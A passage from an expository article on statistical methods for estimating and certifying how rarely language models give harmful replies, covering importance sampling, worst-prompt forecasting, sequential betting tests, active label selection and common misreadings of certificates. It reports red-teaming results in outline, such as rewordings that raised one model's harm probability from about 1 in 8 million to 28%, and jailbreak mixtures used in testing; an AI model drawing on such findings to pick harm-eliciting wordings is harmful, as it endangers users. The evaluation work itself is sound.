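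The method can go badly wrong if the modified model produces some failures far too rarely, a problem researchers call under-coverage. Suppose the original model has a second failing reply with probability 0.09%, and the modified model gives it only once in a million draws. The true failure probability is now 0.1%, but a test of 500 draws will almost always miss the second reply and give an estimate of about 0.01%. About one test in 2,000 will include the second reply, whose weight is 900, and give an estimate of about 180%. The estimate is correct on average over all possible tests, but nearly every test gives an answer about ten times too low, with no sign of a problem.

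Importance sampling still supports a lower bound. The estimate is never negative and its average is no higher than the true probability, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 20 times the true probability in at most 5% of tests. An estimate of 0.01% therefore shows with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at least 0.0005%, provided the tester fixed the modified model in advance. An upper bound is harder because the tester has to rule out failures that the modified model almost never produces. Without other knowledge, that takes as many draws from the original model as ordinary sampling would.

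Angell and colleagues build the modified model by changing the original's activations, which requires access to its parameters. They blend it with the original, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens, to keep the importance weights from becoming extreme. They use one modified model for all requests and compare 1,000 responses from it with 10,000 ordinary responses. They report matching the larger sample with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and estimating probabilities around 0.01% from 500 responses.

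The paper checks its estimates against ordinary sampling only for requests where at least one of 10,000 ordinary responses was harmful. Even with ten harmful responses in 10,000, the 95% interval for the rate is still wide, from 0.05% to 0.18%. The paper also reports much smaller estimates, including 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, that ordinary sampling could not confirm.

Failures can be spread very unevenly over prompts, even among different wordings of the same request. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harm. The estimated probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, Llama-3.1-8B's probability was about 1 in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the worst rewrite. If the other 24 rewrites never failed, the average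 over all 25 would still be 1.1%. Choosing the largest of 25 estimates tends to exaggerate the effect, but they confirmed with ordinary sampling that the worst rewrites did produce harm sooner.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) address much rarer events in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They point out that Angell and colleagues' method needs examples of the failure, which are hard to find when it is very rare. Their method trains a copy of the model to make the event more likely, using a score that gives partial credit before the event occurs. It monitors the weights during training and, when they become unstable, limits how far the copy moves from the original.

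Yang and colleagues measured accuracy on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as one in a billion. For their simplest events, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. With GPT-2 Small, they used 128 responses per estimate for events rarer than 10⁻⁷. On average across these events, 95% of repeated estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is precise enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to certify a limit. The models were also small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, and the events were chosen to test the method, not because they were harmful.

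### Forecasting the worst prompts

Importance sampling and searches over responses cover one prompt at a time. A company preparing to release a model also wants to know how bad the worst of its users' prompts will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper mostly from Anthropic, forecast this from a much smaller test. They distinguish three quantities for n prompts in use:

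- *Worst-query risk* is the highest per-prompt failure probability among the n prompts.
- *Behavior frequency* is the share of prompts whose failure probability is above a chosen threshold.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each prompt once.

The two pharmacy chatbots have the same aggregate risk, 63% for 100 random prompts. But the worst-query risk is always 1% for chatbot A, while for chatbot B it is 100% whenever the sample includes a bad prompt. At a threshold of 50%, the behavior frequency is zero for A and 1% for B.

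The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. It works as follows:

1. Draw test prompts and measure the failure probability f of each.
2. Convert each f to a score, −ln(−ln f), which rises as f rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts at or above it.
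4. Extend the line to the share that corresponds to the planned number of prompts, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln f by the same factor. Suppose the worst 1% of 1,000 test prompts each fail with probability at least 0.01%, and the worst 0.1% with probability at least 0.1%. Then −ln f falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Another factor of 0.75 gives 5.18, so the worst of 10,000 prompts should have a failure probability of about 0.6%. The forecast for 100,000 prompts is about 2%.

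Jones and colleagues tested this on two Claude models, both before and after safety training. They generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these prompts, and compared them with the highest risk actually found among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time, and 86% of the time in the case they highlight, forecasting 90,000 prompts from 900. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the test prompts.

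The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the ten highest values makes the forecast sensitive to which prompts the test includes. The forecast also assumes that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, and that attackers don't adapt.

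Measuring f was another weak point. Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so in most experiments Jones and colleagues instead calculated the probability of one particular harmful text, which can miss other harmful answers. Angell and colleagues used their importance sampling estimates instead. They split 7,725 reworded requests at random, used 30% to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%, and found good agreement. This was a much easier test, because the larger group was only about 2.3 times the size of the smaller one and contained other wordings of the same requests.

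These forecasts have no confidence level, and a guarantee without the straight-line assumption is much weaker. If a tester measures f exactly for 1,000 random prompts, the formula for samples with no failures gives 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of all prompts have a higher f than the highest in the test. Among 90,000 prompts in use, about 270 could therefore have a higher f than any the tester measured, and the test doesn't limit how much higher.

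### Finding extreme prompts in a closed model

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how often prompts cause extreme behavior using only a model's responses. The model always takes the most probable token, so only the prompt is random. Their method, RARETRAP, needs a graded score, such as response length, and works up to a target score in stages. For example, it might draw 100 prompts and keep the ten with the longest responses. It then makes small random changes to those ten to get 100 new prompts whose responses are at least as long as the shortest of the ten responses. Repeating this with the new prompts gives a third set with a higher minimum length. If 20 of the 100 prompts in the third set reach the target length, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%.

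Eshra and colleagues applied this method to 12 models (10 open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), with as few as 200 responses per estimate. They tested for very long responses on all 12 and for repetitive text on the open models. New prompts derived from old ones aren't independent draws, so the binomial bound doesn't apply and the method gives only an estimate.

The prompts also come from an artificial distribution. RARETRAP turns random numbers into tokens using the embeddings of a separate open model, and the estimates change substantially depending on which model is used. Eshra and colleagues present their figures as a common reference for comparing models, not as estimates of how often these behaviors occur in actual use.

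## Sampling in stages to use fewer queries

Most of the methods for rare failures save queries but give only estimates. A tester who needs a bound can save queries by deciding during the test when to stop or which prompts to try next. Clopper–Pearson allows neither, because it assumes that the sample size and sampler are fixed in advance.

### What a query costs

Each draw requires a call to the model, a verdict from the checker and sometimes a label from a person. The pharmacy's 300 draws are cheap because a short program checks them, but large evaluations are expensive. Running one model on 200 tasks of 1,000 questions each, with every question asked five times, takes a million model calls, as Pilditch (2026) calculates in *Knowing When to Stop*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute. In some agent benchmarks, a single task uses hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens.

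A fixed sample can keep using queries after the answer is clear. Suppose the pharmacy plans 773 draws and will certify a failure rate below 1% if it sees at most three failures. A chatbot that fails 10% of the time reaches its fourth failure after 40 draws on average. The pharmacy can stop there, because no later result could change the verdict. It can't stop early for a good chatbot, even after 600 draws without a failure, because the last 173 could still contain four.

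### Stopping when the result looks good

A tester might try to save draws by checking the Clopper–Pearson bound along the way. For a 1% bound, the tester starts with 299 draws and certifies the model if none fail. Otherwise the tester continues to 473 draws and certifies if only one has failed. The next stages are 628 draws with two failures allowed and 773 with three.

Each of these tests is valid alone, but the combination isn't. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the chance of certifying the model is 5.0% at the first check. It rises to 7.6% by the second, 9.3% by the third and 10.7% by the fourth, because each check is another chance for the model to pass by luck. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that a tester who checks continuously without a limit is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. The first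 version of the Illinois group's bias tool had this flaw.

One remedy is to plan the checks and divide the 5% between them. With two checks at 2.5% each, the tester can certify after 368 clean draws, or after 555 draws with one failure. This works for a few planned checks, but not for a tester who wants to check the results after every draw.

Evaluations often have to stop at an unplanned point. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval*, a 2026 paper on how well models read stock charts, mentions budget limits and providers who withdraw a model partway through.

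 The test used in *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* stays valid in both cases, and it descends from a method that Abraham Wald published in 1945.

### Wald's sequential test

Wald's test compares two possible failure rates, one that would be unacceptable and one that the tester hopes for. Suppose these are 1% and 0.1%. The tester keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each draw, the tester multiplies it by the probability of that result at the hoped-for rate, divided by its probability at the unacceptable rate:

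- after a pass, by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.0091
- after a failure, by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.

The tester certifies that the failure rate is below 1% as soon as the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the 5% error probability. With no failures, this takes 332 draws. Each failure cuts the score to a tenth of its value, and it takes about 254 more passes to bring it back up.

| Failures so far | Draws needed, fixed-size test | Draws needed, sequential test |
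|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 332 |
| 1 | 473 | 587 |
| 2 | 628 | 842 |
| 3 | 773 | 1,098 |

The sequential test needs more draws in every row, but the tester doesn't have to choose a row in advance. Someone who plans 299 draws and sees a failure has to abandon the test, whereas a sequential tester can keep drawing.

For a model that fails on 0.1% of prompts, the sequential test ends after 332 draws in 72% of runs and takes about 445 on average. A fixed test with 473 draws would certify the same model 92% of the time, and one with 773 draws would certify it 99% of the time. The sequential test therefore saves a worthwhile number of draws if the tester wants to be nearly sure of certifying a good model, but few otherwise.

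The tester can also stop without certifying the model when the score falls to 0.05. Two failures close together are enough, so the test of a model that fails on 5% of prompts usually ends at the second failure, which comes after 40 draws on average. Stopping this way never raises the chance of certifying a bad model. If a model's failure rate is 0.1% or less, the chance that its score ever falls to 0.05 is at most 5%.

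The result depends heavily on the hoped-for rate. With these multipliers, the score tends to shrink for any model that fails on more than about 0.39% of prompts, so a model with a rate of 0.5% will often never be certified, even though it meets the 1% limit. A tester who expects 0.5% should use that as the hoped-for rate. The test then needs 595 draws if none fail, only 138 passes to make up for each failure, and about 1,940 draws on average for a model with a true rate of 0.5%.

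### Why the error stays at 5%

Statisticians now explain this guarantee as a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets, draw by draw, against the claim that the model fails on 1% of prompts or more. The running score is the gambler's money. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.999 + 0.001 = 1,

so the bet is fair. At a true rate of 2% the average multiplier is about 0.991, and the gambler loses money on average. Whenever the claim is true, then, the gambler's expected money can't rise above $1, whatever rule decides when to stop.

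If the gambler stops on reaching $20 and the chance of ever getting there were above 5%, the expected money would be above 0.05 × $20 = $1, which is impossible. The general result is Ville's inequality, from 1939. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) states it as a limit of α on the probability that the wealth ever exceeds 1/α. In this example the actual probability is close to the limit, because the score rises in steps of less than 1%. At a true rate of 1%, the tester wrongly certifies the model between 4.95% and 5% of the time.

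A score with this property is called an e-process. It is never negative, and if the claim under test is true, its expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time. The tester can change the bet size as results come in, as long as each bet is set before its draw. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that p-values, the usual measure of evidence in a statistical test, become invalid under adaptive stopping, while evidence from successive steps of an e-process can be multiplied.

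E-processes can certify claims other than failure rates. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) uses them to certify that a chosen answer is the one a model gives most often to a fixed prompt. That answer can still be wrong, so the certificate does not bound the failure rate.

### Bounds that hold at every draw

The bet above tests a single limit of 1%. To bound the rate instead, the tester can run a separate bet against every candidate rate and keep the rates whose bets have not reached $20. This gives a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with 95% probability, however often the tester checks the results.

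For example, if the hoped-for rate in each bet is a tenth of the candidate rate, the upper bound after 300 clean draws is 1.10%, compared with 0.99% for Clopper–Pearson. With three failures in 300 draws, it is 3.6%, compared with 2.56%. A bet designed for a model with more failures would give a tighter bound in the case with three failures and a looser one in the case with none.

Pilditch's Bayesian stopping tool, optstop, ends a test once the interval for the score is narrower than a chosen width, which was 5 percentage points in his experiments. Across nine settings with about 2,000 planned trials each, it would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials. The results of the shortened and full tests differed by 0.006 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.022 at most.

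These savings don't carry over to a certificate for rare failures, because an interval 5 points wide can't show that a rate is below 1%. A certificate also needs a guarantee that holds for every true rate, which Bayesian intervals lack. Pilditch notes that a test can end before the first rare event appears, so optstop multiplies the interval's width by five when the estimated score is below 1%. None of the nine settings had a score low enough to trigger this safeguard, which he tested separately.

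### Choosing which prompts to test

A tester can also use fewer queries by sampling more heavily where the outcome is uncertain. The simplest way is to divide the distribution into groups, or strata, with known shares. The earlier model fails on 0.1% of ordinary prompts and 20% of hard ones, so if 10% of prompts are hard, its overall failure rate is 2.09%. With 1,000 draws from the whole distribution, the standard error of the estimate is 0.45 percentage points. Drawing 584 hard prompts and 416 ordinary ones instead, and weighting each group's failure rate by its true share, reduces the standard error to 0.22 points. Plain sampling would need over four times as many draws to match that.

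Active selection changes the chance of drawing each prompt as results arrive. The tester corrects for this with importance sampling weights, applied to prompts instead of responses. If hard prompts make up 10% of the distribution but half of the draws, a failure on a hard prompt counts as 0.2 and a failure on an ordinary prompt counts as 1.8.

Weighted results are no longer simple passes and failures, so Clopper–Pearson doesn't apply, but a bet still works. To test the claim that the failure rate is at least v, the tester multiplies the score after each draw by

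1 + λ(v − S),

where S is the weighted result and λ is the size of the bet. If the claim is true, S averages at least v and the expected multiplier is at most 1. Wald's test above is the special case with v = 1%, no weights and λ = 0.909.

Uneven sampling also limits the size of the bet. The score must never become negative, so λ can be at most 1/(W − v), where W is the largest possible weight. Without weights, the largest bet certifies a 1% limit after 299 clean draws. This rises to 538 when ordinary failures count as 1.8, and to 2,995 if the sampler draws some prompts at a tenth of their natural frequency. Concentrating on hard prompts therefore helps a tester measure a moderate failure rate, but with this bet it takes more draws to show that failures are rare.

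Automatic predictions can reduce the number of human labels needed. A small model or automatic judge first gives every response a surrogate score, which is a guess at the verdict. People then label a sample of the responses, and the tester adds the average difference between their verdicts and the guesses on that sample to the average guess for all responses. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) argues that uniform sampling without such predictions is valid but may miss substantial gains.

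Those gains depend on the judge's guesses being wrong less often than the model fails. If the model fails 2% of the time and the judge is wrong on 4% of responses, the differences between the guesses and the human labels have about twice the variance of the labels. The corrected estimate is then less precise than one from the human labels alone, unless the tester gives the guesses less weight.

### CELEUS and its savings

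*CELEUS* (2026) combines active selection, surrogate scores and a confidence sequence. It starts with a fixed pool of prompts and the model's response to every one of them. Each round works as follows:

1. CELEUS gives each unlabelled response a probability of selection, which is higher where the surrogate score seems likely to be wrong. No probability can fall below a set fraction of its value under uniform sampling, 40% in the main experiments.
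2. It draws one response and obtains the true verdict from a person, a judge model or an answer key.
3. It estimates the pool's failure rate from the known verdicts, the surrogate scores of the rest, and a weighted correction for the response it just checked.
4. It updates the bets against all candidate rates and stops if the remaining interval is narrow enough.

Suppose a pool has 1,000 responses, the surrogate scores add up to 30 failures, and CELEUS draws a response with a score of 0.2 at twice the uniform probability. If the response fails, the estimate for that round is 0.03 + 0.8/2, or 43%. If it passes, the estimate is 0.03 − 0.2/2, or −7%. A single estimate can be far from the true failure rate, but the bets only require estimates to be correct on average, and these are.

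The table gives the median number of labels needed for a 95% interval 5 points wide. The first column of results uses ordinary betting with uniform sampling. The second also uses uniform sampling, but with CELEUS's own estimates and no surrogate scores.

| Data set | Ordinary betting | CELEUS, uniform, no surrogate | Full CELEUS | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 | 54% |
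| MMLU (academic questions) | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 | 60% |
| AG News (news topics) | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 | 62% |

The step from the first column to the second, which uses no surrogate or active selection, accounts for 62% to 82% of the saving. On a test of toxic text, full CELEUS needed 529 labels compared with 745.5 for ordinary betting, a saving of 29%. The paper acknowledges that this result may favour CELEUS because the minimum selection probability was tuned on the same data.

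A tester who only wants an interval 5 points wide may not need to sample in stages. With 1,600 independent draws, the Clopper–Pearson interval is never wider than that, whatever the failure rate. CELEUS's median number of labels was higher than 1,600 on all three data sets, because it lets the tester check the interval after every result and stop at any time.

The freedom is useful only if the method is valid at any time. *CELEUS* tested an earlier tool, Cer-Eval, which uses the same results to group prompts and to compute its interval. On artificial data, Cer-Eval's 95% intervals missed the true rate 16.1% of the time, compared with 2–3% for the betting methods.

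The savings are also in labels, not model calls. On MMLU, CELEUS saves 4,902 labels but needs the model's responses to all 115,700 questions in the pool, while ordinary betting needs only 8,144. CELEUS is therefore cheaper only if a label costs more than about 22 times as much as a model call. For SST-2 and AG News the ratios are about 16 and 12, not counting the cost of the surrogate model. Human labels will often cost that much, but labels from a judge model that makes one call per response will not.

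### Bounds for a benchmark and for a population

Wald's test and Clopper–Pearson use fresh draws from the prompt distribution, so their bounds apply to the whole distribution. CELEUS labels responses from a fixed pool, so its interval applies directly only to that pool. To extend the interval to the distribution the pool came from, CELEUS adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid only if the prompts in the pool were drawn independently from that distribution. The margin can't extend results from a hand-assembled benchmark to users' prompts, because the benchmark isn't a random sample of them.

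The margin depends on the size of the pool, not the number of labels. With CELEUS's settings, it is 0.6 points either way for the 68,221 prompts in SST-2, but 4.7 points for a pool of 1,000. A pool of fewer than about 3,500 prompts can't give an interval 5 points wide for the population, even if people label every prompt. Certifying a rate below 1% would take a pool of more than 21,900 prompts, even with no failures.

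In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) claim only the narrower kind of guarantee, a confidence sequence for a new model's average accuracy on a fixed set of questions. They use earlier models' results on the same questions to predict which ones the new model will answer correctly, and use those predictions to choose the next question. If the predictions are poor, the confidence sequence remains valid but narrows more slowly.

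### Whether active selection beats uniform sampling

Hsu and Shekhar compared four ways of choosing questions on artificial data, including a rule designed to make the bets grow as fast as possible. No rule was best in every situation, and uniform sampling sometimes beat the more elaborate ones. With their simpler type of bet, uniform sampling was competitive in all five situations they tried. They call the paper a preliminary version, and artificial data may not reproduce how real models' errors cluster.

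The limit on bet sizes is one explanation. In their setting, with a candidate accuracy of 50%, the largest bet in favour of a higher accuracy is 0.67 under uniform sampling, but only about 0.095 if the sampling rule gives even one question a tenth of the uniform probability.

Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, found something similar for labels. Items arrive one at a time, and the tester either requests a true label or accepts a model's prediction. They compared an existing method, which requests more labels where the prediction seems uncertain, with requesting labels at a constant rate. The constant rate gave comparable, and often narrower, intervals on three real data sets and an artificial one. They also prove that their own rule for adjusting the rate settles at the highest rate the budget allows. That proof covers only rules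 that ignore the current item, so it doesn't rule out gains from predicting well which items are uncertain.

*CELEUS* reports that its selection rule reduced the variance of the estimates by 27% on SST-2, 20% on MMLU and 5% on AG News, compared with uniform sampling. A tester without good predictions loses little by sampling uniformly and avoids the risk of very large weights.

### Audits that search for weak groups

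Zhou and colleagues test whether the system performs badly for any sizeable group of inputs, instead of estimating its average failure rate. The tester sets a minimum group size, such as 5% of all inputs, and a minimum success rate. At each step, the auditor can use everything learned so far to choose any group and draw an input from it.

This needs no weights. If every sizeable group meets the minimum success rate, so does whichever one the auditor picks, and a bet against that claim can't gain on average. Suppose the minimum is 83% and the auditor bets on 73%. Each failure multiplies the score by 0.27/0.17, or about 1.59, and each success by 0.73/0.83, or about 0.88. If the auditor finds a group where the system succeeds only 60% of the time, the score reaches 20 after about 28 draws.

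Zhou and colleagues tried this on a system that extracts facts about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. Their automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories and often concluded that agreement was below 83% for some group. The same system could have passed a certification based on its average rate. In a separate simulation, an auditor who already knew which group was weak needed only 15 to 25 observations.

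The auditor makes a second bet, against the claim that they have found a weak group, and the system passes the audit if this bet succeeds. Zhou and colleagues prove that this bet can't usefully begin until the auditor has used up a search budget chosen in advance. In their simulations, auditors who followed a sampling plan fixed in advance often passed systems that did have a weak group. Concluding from a pass that every sizeable group is safe requires assuming that the auditor would eventually have found a weak one if it existed, and the 5% error rate doesn't cover the chance that this assumption is wrong.

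## Common misreadings of a certified failure rate

A certificate's conclusion usually fits in one sentence, such as "with 95% confidence, this model fails on at most 1% of prompts from this distribution." Readers can misread it in several ways, and the wording of some published claims encourages these mistakes.

### "There is a 95% chance that the true rate lies in this interval"

A frequentist confidence level of 95% means that if the test were repeated, at least 95% of the resulting bounds would hold in the long run. It describes the procedure, not any single result.

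A 95% confidence level applies to all the bounds a procedure produces, and the share of wrong bounds can be much higher among the results that get published. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 models on 299 prompts each. Unknown to the regulator, 950 of the models fail on 1.1% of prompts and 50 fail on 0.1%. About 35 of the worse models and 37 of the better ones will have no failures, and all 72 will get a certificate for a failure rate of at most 1%. The 35 certificates for the worse models are wrong, but the procedure still meets its 95% confidence level. The other 928 models get higher bounds that are correct, so only 3.5% of the 1,000 bounds are wrong. If companies publish only the results with no failures, nearly half of the published bounds will be wrong.

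The same data can also give different confidence levels. After 299 clean draws, a tester who planned to stop there can claim a 1% limit with 95% confidence, but one who planned up to four checks, as in the earlier example, can claim it with only about 89%. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, call this the reference class problem. One interval belongs to many collections of intervals, the share of correct intervals differs between collections, and frequentist theory has no rule for choosing among them. They quote Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s, on whether a 95% interval, once computed, has a 95% probability of containing the true value. His answer was "obviously in the negative". To get a probability for one model, the regulator would need a prior, such as the 950-to-50 mix above.

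Trained researchers often misread confidence intervals. Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, gave psychology students and researchers six false statements about a 95% interval. Among the researchers, 59% accepted the statement that the true value had a 95% probability of lying inside the interval, and only 3% rejected all six statements. The researchers did hardly better than first-year students who had never studied statistical inference.

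García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, argue that the survey exaggerates the problem because it offered no correct statements and no way to answer "I don't know". When they added two correct statements, master's students preferred those to the false ones, especially after the researchers removed answers the students would rather have left blank. Still, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed about 12 studies of confidence intervals with over 5,700 participants and found similar errors across professions. In surveys of medical residents and nursing faculty in the United States, between 12% and 46% answered correctly. Across the studies, more experience did not consistently improve accuracy.

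It is a mistake to believe that 95% of repeated studies would give an average inside the first study's 95% confidence interval. In simulations, the figure is about 83%, because both studies vary by chance. When a company repeats a certification test, the new observed failure rate may therefore fall outside the old interval by chance.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary et al.) states that the interval "contains the true probability p with probability 1−δ". This is correct for an interval not yet computed, but readers can easily misapply it to the one in the results table.

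### "Each prompt fails at most 1% of the time"

The bound limits the average failure rate across prompts, so a chatbot that always fails on 200 of its 20,000 equally likely prompts can still have a valid 1% certificate. But if the average is at most 1%, at most 2% of draws can land on a prompt where the chatbot fails at least half the time, which is up to 400 prompts in this example.

Another mistake is to convert a failure rate into a number of failing prompts without checking how likely each prompt is. Wang and colleagues write that a certified interval of 40–60% for catastrophic risk means at least 40% of all possible conversations can produce a catastrophic reply. This is true if every conversation is equally likely, but walks over a graph usually make some more likely than others. In the earlier graph, where question A connects to B, C and D, there are six possible two-question conversations.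 "B, then A" and "C, then A" each have probability 1/4. A model that fails on only those two has a failure rate of 50%, even though they are only a third of the possible conversations.

### "No failures in the sample means the model has none"

If a sample of n prompts produces no failures, it shows only that the failure rate is probably below about 3/n. Published tables can make the result look stronger, because the upper bound on the pass rate is 100% for any sample without failures. Even a single acceptable response would give an interval of 2.5–100%.

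In Wang and colleagues' results for the median cybercrime scenario, Nova Premier gave no catastrophic replies in 50 conversations when the sampler picked questions at random, but gave one in 50 when the sampler followed the graph. The medians imply that in at least two of the 40 scenarios, only the graph sampler found a failure. The random sampler can pick the same questions in the same order, sometimes without a jailbreak, so it could have drawn the conversations that failed.

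### "The bound holds against an attacker who chooses prompts"

A certificate bounds the average failure rate over prompts drawn at random, but an attacker who finds one failing prompt can send it every time. To guarantee that each of the pharmacy's 20,000 prompts has at most a 1% chance of failure, the bound on the average would have to be 1% divided by 20,000, or one in 2 million. Certifying that bound takes about 6 million draws without a failure, or 300 per prompt. For a space of 10^10000 prompts, no feasible sample is large enough.

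Chaudhary and colleagues describe LLMCert-B's certificates as "average-case", and Wang and colleagues say that a conversation that produces catastrophic output can be found for any language model. However, Wang and colleagues also say their distributions cover conversations that adversaries with "fixed or adaptive attack strategies" could exploit. Their adaptive sampler can only pick questions from a fixed list, whereas a person can write new ones after reading each reply.

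### "A small rate means few failures"

The number of failures is the rate multiplied by the number of prompts. If a service answers a million prompts a day and fails on 0.1% of them, it fails 1,000 times a day. A sample of 300 prompts with no failures is compatible with almost 10,000 failures a day at that volume. At a rate of 0.1%, someone who sends ten prompts a day for a year has a 97% chance of at least one failure, if failures are independent.

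A small percentage of users can be a large number of people. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports that OpenAI called conversations that raise safety concerns "extremely rare". According to the same data, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's over 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These conversations aren't failures in themselves, but if ChatGPT responded badly to 1% of these users, that would affect about 12,000 people a week.

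Whether a given number of failures is acceptable depends on what the failures are. A thousand rude replies a day are much less serious than a thousand wrong drug doses. The rate also has to use the same unit as the usage count, because 1% per conversation and 1% per message give very different totals.

### "The certificate covers the product"

The certificate covers the system the tester ran, including the model's weights, system prompt, sampling settings, filters and tools. A company can change any of these without changing the product's name.

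A failure rate certified for one version of a model may not hold after an update. In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, and its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that this reduced the number of responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80%. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of responses that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 92% for prompts about psychosis and from 77% to 91% for prompts about suicide. A certificate from before the update would have described a system that most users no longer had. Another update could make the model less safe, and the old certificate would not reflect that change either.

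The rise from 27% to 92% means 89% fewer failures, and the rise from 77% to 91% means 61% fewer. Both reductions are outside OpenAI's range of 65–80%, so the company probably measured the two sets of figures on different prompts. More generally, AWS's guide *Amazon Titan Text Premier* states that safety depends on both the model and the test data, and advises customers to test the model for their own use.

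Readers can easily overlook that a certified failure rate depends on which filters were on during testing. LLMCert-B's bounds for Gemini come from tests with its safety filters off, so they may be too pessimistic for a customer who leaves the filters on. Wang and colleagues credit Nova Premier's low rates largely to its built-in guardrails, so their bounds are of little use for judging the same model without them. After any change to the filters, the tester needs new samples and can't combine them with the old ones.

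### "If each certificate is 95% sure, so is the whole set"

Each 95% certificate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so up to 12.5 in a set of 250 can be wrong on average. For LLMCert-B's 6,854 certificates, that average could be as high as about 343. The actual number is probably lower because Clopper–Pearson is conservative, but nobody can tell which certificates are wrong.

The risk is greatest when someone picks out the worst of many results. Suppose a model has a true pass rate of 90% on each of 250 prompt sets. With 50 draws per set, about six sets will have 40 passes or fewer by chance, and their 95% intervals will lie entirely below 90%. A company would waste money trying to fix the model's performance on those six sets.

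To make all 250 certificates hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, the tester can divide the 5% error probability by 250. This Bonferroni correction works even if the certificates depend on each other. It lowers the bound on the pass rate for 50 clean draws from about 0.929 to 0.832. A tester who plans for joint confidence can get back to 0.929 with 125 clean draws per certificate, or about 170 to cover all 6,854.

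The guaranteed confidence in a ranking of models can be lower than the confidence in each model's interval. For one BOLD sentence, Chaudhary and colleagues concluded that Mistral is "provably worse" than Gemini and GPT-4, and that both are worse than Llama "with high confidence", a claim they limit to that sentence. If the ranking rests on intervals that don't overlap, it depends on six interval ends, each with up to a 2.5% chance of error. These chances could add up to 15%, so the guaranteed confidence in the whole ranking is 85%, or less if they chose the sentence because of its results.

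### "The average of the bounds is an interval for the average"

Chaudhary and colleagues report average bounds of 80–96% for GPT-4 under the jailbreak mixture on BOLD. This range is the average of 250 intervals, each for a different pass rate, though it looks like a 95% interval for GPT-4's average pass rate. Adding more sentences would make the average rate more certain but would not narrow this range.

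A valid interval requires first deciding which average it describes. The table uses a model with a sample pass rate of 90% for illustration.

| Quantity | Data | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate for one sentence | 45 of 50 draws | 78–97% |
| Average over the 250 tested sentences | 11,250 of 12,500 draws | 89.5–90.5% |
| Average over all the profession sentences in BOLD | 225 of 250 sentences, one draw each | about 86–93% |

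The last row is valid because Chaudhary and colleagues picked the 250 sentences at random. It uses only one draw per sentence, because 50 draws for the same sentence aren't independent draws from the whole collection.

The binomial interval for the 250 tested sentences assumes that every draw has the same chance of passing, but each sentence has its own rate. *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities* (2014) derives valid bounds for this case and describes one-sided Clopper–Pearson bounds as "not completely robust" when the rates differ. The error can be very small. Suppose one draw in a large sample fails with probability 5.1% and the others can't fail. Whenever that draw fails, the 95% lower bound on the average failure rate is slightly too high, so the bound is wrong 5.1% of the time instead of at most 5%. *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success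 probability* (Bancal and Sekatski, 2022) gives formulas that need only the total number of passes, the number of draws and the confidence level. With 1,250 failures in 12,500 draws, the choice of formula makes no practical difference.

Wang and colleagues report medians instead of averages. Since every certificate has 50 draws, the result is roughly the interval for the scenario that happened to rank in the middle. Repeating the test would probably put a different scenario in the middle, so this isn't an interval for the median rate either.

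### What a certificate has to report

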